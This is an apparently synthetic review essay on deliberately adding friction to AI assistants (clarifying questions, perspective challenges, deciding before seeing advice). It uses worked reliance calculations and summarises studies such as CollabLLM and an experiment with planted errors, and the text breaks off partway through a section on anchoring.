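# Deliberate friction in AI assistants: clarifying questions, challenges, co-creation steps and time limits, and whether they help

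## What friction means and how its effects are measured

Friction in an AI assistant is a step, question, delay or restriction that designers deliberately add to change how the user thinks or acts. Most chatbots have very little friction. The user types a request and gets a fluent answer within seconds, ready to copy. Designers usually add friction to stop people from accepting wrong answers, though some care more about keeping users involved in the work or helping them learn from it.

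Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether to repair a twelve-year-old boiler or replace it. Without friction, the assistant recommends replacement, gives its reasons and offers to draft an email to an installer. With a clarifying question, it first asks how often the boiler has broken down and how long the owner expects to stay in the house. With a perspective challenge, it argues against the option the owner favours, for example by pointing out that a new boiler may not pay for itself before the house is sold. With a co-creation step, it waits for the owner to list the costs they know about, then bases its comparison on that list. With a time limit, the owner sees the recommendation and has sixty seconds to accept or reject it. The assistant may make the same recommendation in all five cases, and that recommendation may be wrong.

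A time limit caps how long the user can take, while a delay makes the user wait for the assistant's answer. The two may well have opposite effects.

Some researchers use the word "friction" for things going wrong. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, found this kind of friction in 49.7% of 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, sampled in April and May 2026. It often led to clarification or learning, and users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations where it occurred. These breakdowns were unintended, so they are poor evidence on whether adding friction helps. However, about half of the conversations to which a designer would add an extra question already contain some trouble.

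### Why designers add effort on purpose

Chen and Schmidt (2024) argue in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* that making things easy, the standard design advice, can do harm. One-click buying, for example, removes the pause in which a shopper might reconsider. Their model sorts useful friction by purpose. Friction can strengthen self-control, interrupt automatic behaviour, push people to act, or sacrifice some efficiency so that people explore. They support the model with examples rather than an experiment, and only part of it concerns judgement.

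The most commonly cited purpose of friction in AI assistants is to interrupt automatic thinking. This argument draws on dual-process theory in psychology, which distinguishes fast, habitual thinking ("System 1") from slow, effortful thinking ("System 2"). On this view, a confident, well-written answer encourages fast thinking, and a step before or after it should prompt slower thinking. Recent findings have added to the worry about effortless use. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people who had used AI help were more likely to give up without it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) discusses Shaw and Nave's "cognitive surrender", the habit of adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny.

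*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recounts an objection to the two-system theory from the psychologists Keren and Schul. They argued that speed, effort and awareness do not always go together in experiments, so a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic. The division of the mind into two separate systems is therefore a metaphor at best. This matters for friction because slowing users down may not make them deliberate. A user who waits thirty seconds for an answer may spend that time thinking about something else. If friction helped only by slowing people's thinking, a time limit should hurt, since it hurries the user.

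### Three mechanisms and five conversational moves

*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) has the most useful classification of friction designs so far. Chen and Gero identified 73 designs in 24 recent papers on human-computer interaction. Many of these designs were for phones and social media rather than chatbots. They classified each design by what the user had to do that the ordinary interaction would not require, and most fell under one of three mechanisms.

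- Eliciting a user contribution: the user must supply information, reasoning, judgement or action beyond the usual. One design makes learners answer questions about AI-written code before they can use it. Clarifying questions and co-creation steps belong under this heading.
- Restricting access: the system delays, gates or withholds something that would otherwise be available at once. Examples are a thirty-second wait before an AI suggestion appears, and a second button that the user must press to see it.
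- Reshaping the output: the system changes the amount, form or role of what it presents, so that the user has to interpret it differently. One design delivers code as scrambled blocks; another answers every idea with harsh criticism. Most perspective challenges fit best under this mechanism.

The mechanisms overlap. An interface that makes people decide before they see the AI's suggestion both elicits a judgement and withholds advice, so Chen and Gero list it under both mechanisms. A time limit on the user's response doesn't clearly fit any of them. The closest design in their collection is a dialog box that interrupts an app after twenty minutes so the user can choose whether to continue. The scheme is useful for sorting designs, but the collection came from an exploratory search, so it is weak evidence of how common each design is.

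They also propose that friction is productive when it directs the user's effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the content the model produced. They rejected several of their own draft designs that failed this test, including random capital letters and shaking text, which made answers harder to read without encouraging thought. In their trial with 24 people, all six frictions they kept increased both participants' workload and their feeling of owning the text.

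*Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) draws on the study of conversation. It defines "positive friction" as intentional moves that slow an interaction for the sake of a better long-term result, even if the user finds them unwelcome, and names five kinds.

- Assumption reveal: the speaker states something they had been taking for granted. The boiler assistant might mention that it is assuming a gas supply.
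- Reflective pause: the speaker hesitates, or stops to change plan.
- Reinforcement: the speaker repeats an earlier statement for emphasis.
- Overspecification: the speaker gives more detail than anyone requested, such as restating every condition of a booking while confirming it.
- Probing: the speaker asks about the situation, the conversation so far or the plan.

Of these five moves, Chen and Gero classify only probing as eliciting a contribution in their own scheme. They put assumption reveal, reinforcement and overspecification under reshaping the output, and the pause under "Other". So four of the five moves do not require the user to do anything. These four make the conversation longer and add information to it, which is a much weaker intervention than refusing to continue until the user answers.

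It is also hard to tell when a friction move has occurred. İnan and colleagues gave ten engineering undergraduates a short lecture and asked them to label the turns of existing dialogues about travel bookings and household tasks. The best agreement was about 0.42 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it fell to 0.38 for the finer subcategories. This is modest, but in line with other attempts to label discourse. The students disagreed because judging when friction is present is subjective, which is a problem for designers who are meant to use the concept.

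The evidence that the moves help comes from annotated and simulated dialogues. İnan and colleagues had a language model label one random turn in each of 1,000 booking dialogues, and found that models inferred the user's satisfaction more accurately where certain kinds of friction appeared. This is a correlation, and dialogues with friction may differ in other ways. In the simulations, one language model played the assistant and another played the user. Booking success rose from 56.4% without friction to 62.8% with assumption reveal, probing and overspecification together. In a text-based household world, probing alone raised success from 51.5% to 59.0%, but all three moves together lowered it to 46.1%, below the version with no dialogue at all. The researchers suspect that the dialogue used up a limited number of steps.

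These runs show that more friction can be worse than none, but they tell us very little about human judgement because they had no human participants. The household baseline also could not talk to the user at all, so some of the gain from probing may come just from being able to ask the user questions.

### Reliance, and the things that resemble it

Friction improves a person's judgement when it helps them accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, which is called appropriate reliance. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Discrimination is the gap between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The gap is zero for a user who accepts everything or rejects everything.

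All of these describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people may rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely appropriately. Someone can rate an assistant highly because it agrees with them.

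The same caution applies to three other measures that friction experiments often report. Satisfaction is how much users liked the assistant. Workload is how much effort they report, usually on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which covers mental demand, effort and frustration, among other things. Felt ownership is the sense that the finished work is one's own. All three are worth knowing, and a designer may want ownership for its own sake. But a friction could increase workload and felt ownership without reducing the number of errors users accept.

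### A worked example

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 80 are right. A user who rejects an answer works the problem out alone and is right half the time, sometimes by arriving back at the rejected answer. At first, the user accepts 90% of the right answers (72) and 60% of the wrong ones (12). The user rejects the other 16 answers and gets 8 of those problems right alone, for a total of 80 correct decisions.

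| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No friction | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 80 |
| Friction that cuts both rates | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 74 |
| Friction that cuts only the second rate | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 82 |

Both frictions lower overreliance by 20 points, but one leads to six fewer correct decisions and the other to two more. An experiment that reported only overreliance would not show this difference. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance and 8 reported underreliance, though some that omitted one of these partly captured it with other measures.

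If *a* is the share of right answers that users accept (useful acceptance) and *b* is the share of wrong answers they accept (overreliance), the number of correct decisions is 50 + 40*a* − 10*b*. A one-point drop in useful acceptance therefore loses four times as many correct decisions as a one-point drop in overreliance gains. A friction that cuts overreliance by 20 points increases the number of correct decisions only if it lowers useful acceptance by less than 5 points.

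The exchange rate depends on the accuracy of both the assistant and the user. If the assistant were right only half the time, the two effects would cancel and indiscriminate friction would do no harm. If it were right 95 times in 100, the rate would be nineteen to one. So an experiment that plants errors in half the answers will make indiscriminate friction look better than it would with a more accurate assistant. Indiscriminate friction also does less harm when the user is more accurate. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone loses nothing by accepting fewer of this assistant's answers, right and wrong alike. The calculation also gives every mistake equal weight. Where one accepted error could injure somebody, the middle row of the table might be the better option.

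### Measuring reliance in experiments

A user who agrees with the AI may have already held the same view, so most experiments ask for an answer twice, once before the AI's advice and once after. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 did this. Researchers can then compute the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the advice. For numerical estimates, they use the weight of advice, which is the distance the user moved divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 400, sees advice of 600 and settles on 500 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

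In a two-step experiment, answering first is itself a friction. It is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes a person reason about a decision before they can proceed, and even the control group goes through it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, chose the two-step format partly because they wanted paid online participants to engage with the questions and thought that a single step would inflate overreliance. Any effect they measured is therefore in addition to the effect of answering first, and the same feature may have a different effect in an ordinary chatbot.

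Their experiment is also the nearest real counterpart to the worked example. Four hundred people answered difficult law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, with advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong by design. One group saw a disclaimer, one saw uncertain words highlighted, and one got the reasoning without the final answer. A control group got plain advice. Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the user's first answer differed from the advice, and computed three figures:

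- relative LLM reliance, the share of cases with better advice in which the user followed it;
- relative self-reliance, the share of cases with no better advice in which the user did not follow it;
- the appropriate reliance ratio, the rate of following good advice divided by the rate of following bad advice.

The interventions mostly made people follow the advice less, whether it was good or bad. On the law questions, highlighting and the missing answer both significantly reduced overreliance. Useful reliance also fell, but not significantly. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the law questions. Participants answered 36.0% of those questions correctly alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had sided with the advice whenever it was right and with themselves whenever they were. Each person answered only two law questions, so the experiment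 could easily have missed a small improvement in telling good advice from bad, but its results still offer little support for friction in general.

A higher ratio between the two rates does not by itself mean that people decided better. In the worked example, the ratio rises from 1.5 (90 divided by 60) to 1.75 (70 divided by 40) under the friction that leads to six fewer correct decisions, while the gap between the rates stays at 30 points.

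*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people rely on an AI from when they rely on it. It starts with an ideal decision-maker who always sides with the user or the AI, whichever is more likely to be right. This decision-maker must then accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the real users did, but can still choose when. The resulting drop in performance is the loss from relying too much or too little. The remaining gap between this constrained decision-maker and the real users is "discrimination loss", the loss from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong occasions.

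A simplified version of this method can be applied to the example. A perfect judge would accept all 80 right answers, reject the 20 wrong ones and score 90. The real user accepted 84 answers and scored 80, while a perfect judge who had to accept 84 would score 88. So the user lost two decisions by accepting too many answers and eight, the discrimination loss, by choosing badly which ones to accept. The gap in acceptance rates can widen without reducing this loss. The selective friction widens the gap to 50 points, but the discrimination loss is still eight decisions because 8 right answers are rejected and 8 wrong ones accepted.

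Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law-school admission questions. People accepted the AI's answers too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss was discrimination loss. The main calculation uses a benchmark close to hindsight, which may exaggerate that loss, but a more cautious benchmark led to the same conclusions. If the pattern is common, a friction that only makes people more sceptical addresses the smaller part of the problem.

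All of this assumes that an answer is right or wrong and that the user either accepts or rejects it. But in a conversation with a chatbot, the boiler owner may adopt the assistant's list of costs, ignore its recommendation and repeat one of its mistakes to the installer, and an acceptance rate won't capture that. Ibrahim and colleagues add that influence builds up over many turns, and that some requests, such as relationship advice, have no agreed right answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) notes that final outcomes don't show whether someone weighed an answer before accepting it or accepted it blindly.

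The proposed remedies for the limits of acceptance rates are to measure how much of the assistant's text remains in the user's final draft, record whether people open sources or ask follow-up questions, and check later whether they achieved what they wanted. Each provides information that acceptance rates do not, but can still mislead, since a person may have good reasons to copy a correct paragraph or may open a source without reading it. The strongest evidence on whether people can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones still comes from experiments in which the researchers know which answers are wrong, usually because they planted the errors.

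## Clarifying questions before an answer

A clarifying question is one the assistant asks before answering, to learn what the user wants. The boiler owner can tell the assistant how often the boiler has broken down, and that can change the recommendation. Other questions are mainly meant to make the user think. If the assistant asked whether its advice followed from the costs it had listed, the owner's reply would add no information about the boiler, and any benefit would come from the owner's own reasoning.

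A clarifying question can both improve the answer and prompt the user to think, since people who have to say what matters to them may work it out for the first time. But the question succeeds if the answer fits better, even if the user replied without much thought. There is no obvious reason it would make users check the answer more carefully, and it could make them check it less carefully.

### From request to reply

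To ask a useful question, an assistant has to detect that the request is underspecified, meaning that reasonable readings of it call for different answers. Language models have often failed to ask for clarification of such requests. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) tested models on a benchmark of conversational questions labelled as ambiguous or clear. GPT-4o asked for clarification on 15% of the ambiguous questions and 4% of the clear ones. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did so on 16% and 10%. Both models are now old, and their low rates of asking don't prove that they missed the ambiguity, because a model can detect both readings and still answer the likelier one.

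Whether to ask is a standard problem in decision theory, known as the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966, and *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to assistants built on language models. The assistant starts with a probability for each thing the user might mean. It estimates the value of the best action it could take now. Then it estimates the value of the best action it could take after each possible reply, and averages these by how likely each reply is. The difference is what the question is worth, and the assistant should ask only if that exceeds the cost of asking:

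net value of asking = (expected value of acting after the reply) − (value of acting now) − (cost of the question)

If no candidate question has a positive net value, the assistant should act on what it already has.

Suppose the owner types "write to the installer about the boiler". The assistant estimates a 70% chance that the owner wants a quote on a new boiler and a 30% chance that they want a repair visit. The right email is worth 10 points to the owner. If the owner answers a clarifying question accurately, the assistant will write the right email, so asking yields 10 points minus a penalty for the trouble of answering. The value of not asking depends on what happens after a wrong guess.

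| What a wrong guess leads to | Value of a wrong email | Best expected value without asking | Gain from knowing the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner notices and gets a new draft in one message | 8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| The owner gives up on the draft | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| The assistant sends the email itself and the installer acts on it | −40 | 0 (by sending nothing) | 10 |

The assistant is equally uncertain in all three cases, but if asking a question takes 1 point from the owner, it should guess in the first case and ask in the other two.

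The assistant may also have a better option than guessing. An email that requests both a repair visit and a quote might be worth 9 points to the owner under either reading. The gain from asking then falls to 1 point in the second case, which only just offsets the burden of the question. Asking is also less valuable when the reply is unreliable. If the owner misreads the question one time in ten, the assistant ends up with the right email 90% of the time, and the gain in the second case drops from 3 points to 2.

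All of this depends on the 70% being accurate. An overconfident assistant that gave the more likely reading a 95% chance would calculate a gain of half a point from asking and skip a question that actually gains three points.

A simpler rule is to ask whenever uncertainty is above a threshold. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares its own method, REVOIR, with alternatives that include a rule of this kind. That rule measures uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the possible readings. A 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits whatever the stakes, so an entropy threshold would make the assistant ask in all three boiler cases or in none.

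The same reasoning applies to choosing which question to ask. REVOIR generates several candidate questions and actions, estimates the value of each, and asks only if the best question has a higher estimated value than the best action. A variant instead looks for the question whose reply would carry the most information, which is not always the most useful question. The boiler's serial number, for example, would identify one unit among millions but probably leave the email unchanged. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that a reply has no positive value as information if it doesn't change the assistant's beliefs, what it has permission to do, or the value of any later action.

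The timing of a clarifying question affects how disruptive it is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites a 2004 study by Adamczyk and Bailey, which showed that the outcome of a task depends on when an interruption comes. If an assistant works for an hour on its own, an early question can prevent wasted work, but the assistant may not yet have found the ambiguity that matters.

The last step is to use the reply, and assistants can fail at it. One participant in Wu and colleagues' user study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given. Another, using a different version of the assistant, got the same questions repeatedly. Answering a question takes effort, and the user gets no benefit from it if the assistant ignores the reply.

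### Why chatbots guess, and how training can change it

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains them to produce replies that people rate highly. According to Wu and colleagues, the established methods mostly reward one reply at a time. A clarifying question scores badly under these methods because it contains no answer and looks unhelpful next to a complete, confident reply. Its benefit comes a turn or two later, and the rating does not include it.

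The CollabLLM paper gives the example of a request for a function that splits a text file into words. The model without CollabLLM training wrote the code at once and added steps the user had not requested, such as removing common words. The model with CollabLLM training asked about these choices first. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured the instant code because it looked more complete. A reward for immediate correctness gave both replies zero, since the code was wrong and the question was not an answer. Only a reward that took later turns into account clearly favoured the question.

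CollabLLM trains a model on that kind of reward. For each candidate reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The system scores the whole simulated conversation on whether it reached the user's goal, how much text the user had to read and write, and how engaging another language model judged it to be. The reply's reward is the average score across its simulated conversations. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between benefit and the amount of computation.

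Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with this method and compared it with the same model without this training and with a version they had only prompted to ask questions. The table shows how one trained version performed with simulated users.

| | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained on later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target text (BLEU score) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
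| Programming problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Hard mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The headline figure of 18.5% better task performance is the average of this version's relative gains over the prompted model on the three tasks. On mathematics, a rise of four percentage points is a relative gain of 32%. The trained model also scored 46.3% higher on "interactivity", but that gain is less impressive because training had rewarded a similar rating.

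Training also made the model ask clarifying questions more often. On the benchmark of ambiguous and clear questions, the trained model asked for clarification on about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, and about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates widened from about 7 points to 25, so the model became better at telling when to ask, but it also asked more unnecessary questions.

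Wu and colleagues then had 201 online workers each write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants, over at least eight turns. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the untrained one, and the work took 10.4% less time. The work also took 15.6% less time than with the prompted model, which often asked needless questions. One participant liked that the trained assistant's questions made them think of things they "never thought of", so some of these questions prompted reflection as well as collecting information. The study is good evidence that well-timed questions make an assistant more pleasant and efficient to write with. But participants rated their own documents and the study had no planted errors, so it doesn't show whether the questions help people judge the assistant's output more accurately.

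Later methods use other signals. ReflectionDPO, introduced by Patel and colleagues in 2025, trains a model to ask questions that bring its behaviour closer to that of an all-knowing "oracle". *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* adapts it as a comparison. PRISM, by Fu and colleagues (2026), learns when an intervention's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. These methods aim to make the assistant ask when the reply would matter, which a standing instruction to ask questions does not achieve.

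### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing the Model Spec*, which presented the first version in May 2024, listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours. By February 2025 the default also included stating assumptions, according to the list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tied questions to risk. It told the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

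The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the document now rests on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the model should address the possible meanings of an ambiguous request if it can. It should check with users when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, because this replaces the user's judgement with the model's own.

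Covering all the bases, like the email that requests both a repair visit and a quote, works well when a combined answer is short and serves either reading. It works badly when the user has to read two long answers to find the relevant one. None of these versions sets a threshold in its published wording on clarification. "When necessary" and "as needed" leave the model to judge how likely a misunderstanding is and how serious it would be.

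Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should act, mostly favours good values and judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. On that approach, a model would decide case by case whether to ask a clarifying question.

In products, clarifying questions are most common before long or costly tasks. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's deep research tool and Anthropic's toolkit for building agents as examples. This fits the value-of-information rule, since a wrong guess wastes more time when the task takes half an hour than when it takes three seconds.

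Another approach is to let the user correct the assistant while it works. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, could show a plan at the start so that users could redirect it mid-response, without extra turns. The assistant may still guess wrong, but the user can correct it before the response is finished. This depends on the user reading the plan, whereas a clarifying question stops the work until the user replies.

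### An experiment with planted errors

Most research on clarifying questions measures whether the answer improves and whether users like the exchange. Zheng and colleagues studied what people do with the answer. They recruited 180 people online and gave each person three of six everyday decisions: choosing earbuds, a smart lock, an apartment or a car, or planning a dinner or a weekend in New York. Half got the assistant's response straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions.

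Each scenario contained three smaller decisions, and each decision combined a firm requirement with a preference left to the participant. In the smart-lock scenario, the lock had to be installed within one week, and the assistant could ask whether the participant wanted to install it themselves or pay someone to do it. Each question had two options, each with a benefit and a drawback.

The researchers prepared the paragraphs of every response in advance. Each participant saw one response that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. The faulty responses still followed the participant's stated preferences. For example, someone who wanted to install the lock themselves would get a plan for doing so, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find every error by checking the response against them.

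Participants then either chose to use the response as it was or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Discrimination | 22 points | 24 points |
| Average time reviewing a response | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
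| Faulty responses where the participant named the error | 38% | 30% |
| Faulty responses where the participant later reported noticing the error | 50% | 40% |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who had answered questions accepted more responses, both correct and faulty. Both increases were statistically significant and similar in size, so their ability to tell the two apart barely changed. They also spent significantly less time reviewing responses. This was true for correct responses as well as faulty ones, so they weren't just spending less time on errors they had found. They named and noticed fewer errors, in line with the other results, but these decreases were not significant, and the experiment was too small to settle whether questions made people worse at finding errors.

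Participants who had answered questions also felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better (5.4 against 4.9 out of 7) and felt less need to double-check (5.1 against 5.7). General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, but when asked directly, 81% of those who had answered questions agreed that the questions made them trust the response more.

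Whether this shift does harm depends on how often the assistant is right. In the earlier worked example, the assistant is right 80% of the time. With the acceptance rates from this experiment, the questions would raise the number of correct decisions in that example from about 70 to 75 in 100, because most of the extra acceptances would be of right answers. The shift would do harm if the assistant were right less than about 46% of the time. These calculations again give every mistake equal weight. In the experiment, two-thirds of the responses were faulty, far more than most people would tolerate from a real assistant.

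Most of the additional acceptance of faulty responses occurred when the error was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted these responses unchanged 60% of the time, compared with 43% when the error was in the part that no question had addressed and 39% in the group without questions. They also named the error less often when it was in a part the assistant had asked about (23% against 37%).

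Participants did not always act on the errors they noticed. Among the faulty responses where they later said they had noticed the specific problem, they left the faulty paragraph alone in 24%. This rose to 90% where they had only suspected that something was wrong, and 92% where they had noticed nothing. Participants gave these reports after the researchers had revealed the errors, so hindsight may have influenced them. If these reports are roughly accurate, a vague suspicion does very little to stop people from accepting a bad answer.

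### Feeling understood

Zheng and colleagues' main explanation draws on the theory of conversational grounding, which describes how people establish that they understand each other well enough to carry on. When someone asks a question, hears the reply and visibly acts on it, the matter feels settled. The participant who chose to install the lock themselves and then read a plan that reflected this had good evidence that the assistant had registered their choice, but none that it had checked the delivery date. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people take the assistant's use of their answer as a sign that it has also checked such details, so they stop checking themselves.

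This account fits the findings that participants felt less need to double-check, that their general trust did not change, and that the errors they missed were concentrated around the questions. But the design cannot separate it from a simpler explanation, that people may look less closely at a paragraph that suits them, whether or not anyone asked them about it first. The questions also personalised the response, because paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about followed the participant's own choice. The remaining paragraph followed a random choice, as did every paragraph in the group without questions.

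Personalisation also makes the acceptance rates harder to interpret. A participant who wanted professional installation but got instructions for doing it themselves had a good reason to request a change, even if the response met every requirement. Requests for changes based on preference fell from 19% of responses to 11% when the assistant asked questions, so some of the rise in acceptance of correct responses reflects better answers rather than less careful reading. People in the group without questions may also have rejected some faulty responses for reasons unrelated to the error. The 22-point and 24-point gaps are therefore only a rough measure of how well each group could tell good responses from bad ones.

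A third explanation is that participants who had answered questions had already thought about two of the three topics, so they could read the response faster. This could explain some of the time saved, but not why they accepted more errors on those two topics.

An experiment with two more groups could separate the first two explanations. The first group would get responses that matched preferences they had given in an earlier survey, without being asked any questions by the assistant. The second group would answer the assistant's questions but get responses that ignored their answers. If the first group also missed more errors, the response's fit with their preferences would be the more likely cause.

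The experiment has other limits. Participants sent a fixed request and never received a revised response, and the apartment and lock tasks had no real consequences for them. Zheng and colleagues tested only broken requirements in the main study, to leave room for differences to show. In a pilot with 21 people, six had found a broken requirement but only one had found a factual error that contradicted the sources. People might therefore often miss factual errors with or without questions.

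The design also kept the number of faulty responses the same in both groups. That was necessary to measure how people checked them, but it removed one of the main benefits of asking. In ordinary use, a question about the budget could prevent an answer that exceeds it. The experiment measured how many of the remaining errors the questions make people miss, but not how many errors they prevent, and the net effect on users depends on both.

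### Good questions, poor questions and what comes after

Other studies found more benefit from clarifying questions, mostly because they measured different outcomes. In a 2023 study of web search by Zou and colleagues, included in Zheng and colleagues' review, high-quality questions led people to explore more deeply and improved their search performance, while low-quality questions made it worse. Sayres and colleagues (2026) found that answers in health conversations felt more relevant and tailored when the assistant first asked about the user's situation. Other experiments found that people preferred documents written after follow-up questions, or that questions improved data cleaning.

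Zheng and colleagues' participants mostly disagreed that answering the questions took extra effort, which is unsurprising since each question had only two options. But Jung and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, found that clarifying questions could demand more mental effort, though they could also increase trust and confidence. In Wu and colleagues' study of writing, the assistant with a standing instruction to ask questions took more of people's time than the one trained to ask when it would help.

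These findings are compatible because a good question can improve the answer without making the user better at spotting its remaining errors. The question gives the assistant information it lacks, so the answer fits better and the user is happier. A user who correctly believes that the assistant has understood their wishes also has some reason to check less. But it is a mistake to extend that trust to matters its questions didn't cover, such as whether the assistant checked the delivery date.

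Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that the usual decision rule is incomplete, because it includes the user's time and the interruption but not the errors that the user will miss afterwards. Suppose that one response in five is faulty and that questions raise the acceptance of faulty responses by 13 percentage points, as they did in this experiment. Asking then raises the overall chance of accepting a faulty response by 2.6 percentage points. If such a mistake loses 50 points on the scale of the boiler example, the expected loss is 1.3 points, more than the 1 point allowed for the question itself. This estimate is rough, since some of the 13-percentage-point increase came from personalisation, but it shows that the loss is not negligible where errors are serious.

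A design that kept both benefits would ask only questions whose replies could change the answer, and then address the remaining errors. Zheng and colleagues propose three ways to address these errors but tested none of them.

The first is to automatically check the parts of the answer that the user is least likely to check. The assistant already has a record of which topics it asked about, so it could compare those parts of its draft with the user's stated requirements before showing the answer. This looks like the most promising of the three because it does not rely on the user to notice errors. It works best for explicit requirements, such as a deadline or a price limit, and less well if the model that made the error also does the checking.

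The second is to show users what the questions did and did not settle. In the smart-lock example, the assistant could state that it followed the user's choice to install the lock themselves, and separately that the bracket's delivery date still needed checking against the one-week deadline. Zheng and colleagues warn that labeling a whole topic "covered" could strengthen the false impression that it needs no further attention.

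The third is to add a question after the answer that prompts users to check it against their requirements, for example by asking them to compare the proposed schedule with their deadline. This would be a different kind of friction, meant to make users think rather than to inform the assistant, and it would use up some of the time that the clarifying questions had saved. It would make most sense for topics the assistant had already asked about, because participants in this experiment missed the most errors there.

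## Asking users to decide before they see the AI's advice

Designers can make users reach their own conclusion before they see the assistant's, instead of adding a check after they have read it. The boiler owner would have to choose "repair" or "replace" before the assistant gave its recommendation, and could then keep or change that choice.

Deciding first might help because users weigh the evidence before the AI's recommendation can influence them, and because a disagreement between the two answers shows where to look more closely. But users may also become attached to their first choice and dismiss good advice, so deciding first could reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. Experiments can measure both effects when a decision has a right answer, but measuring them is harder when users first draft a text of their own.

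### From medical checklists to AI advice

Cognitive forcing comes from safety-critical fields such as medicine and aviation, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) report that diagnostic errors often come from bias and poor use of information rather than a lack of knowledge. One remedy is to teach clinicians about common reasoning errors and hope they remember the lesson when they need it. Cognitive forcing instead intervenes while they are making the decision. It can take the form of a checklist that brings up diagnoses they may not have thought of, a diagnostic time-out in which they must stop and reconsider, or a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative. The studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite suggest that forcing improves diagnosis more than teaching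 does.

These medical techniques mostly make clinicians doubt their first idea. A doctor who thinks a patient's chest pain is heartburn might have to rule out a heart attack before sending the patient home. Asking AI users to decide first instead protects their first idea from the AI's influence. It gives them no reason to question that idea, and stating it may make it harder to abandon. The success of checklists and time-outs is therefore only weak evidence that deciding first will help.

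### How early advice pulls judgement

Anchoring is people's tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information they receive and adjust too little from it. An AI recommendation can act as an anchor when users see it before deciding. They may start from the recommendation and look for reasons to move away from it, instead of starting from the evidence.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, measured this effect with 260 people who judged nine fictional criminal cases. Participants read witness testimony that clearly pointed to guilt or innocence, and a simulated AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. In three cases, its rating contradicted the testimony. One group rated the defendant's guilt from 0 to 100 before seeing the AI's assessment. The other group first confirmed or modified the assessment, then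 gave their own rating after it was removed from the screen.

When the testimony clearly pointed to innocence but the AI wrongly indicated guilt, the AI's assessment raised the average rating by about ten points, from 18.1 among people who had not yet seen it to 28.2 among those who had.

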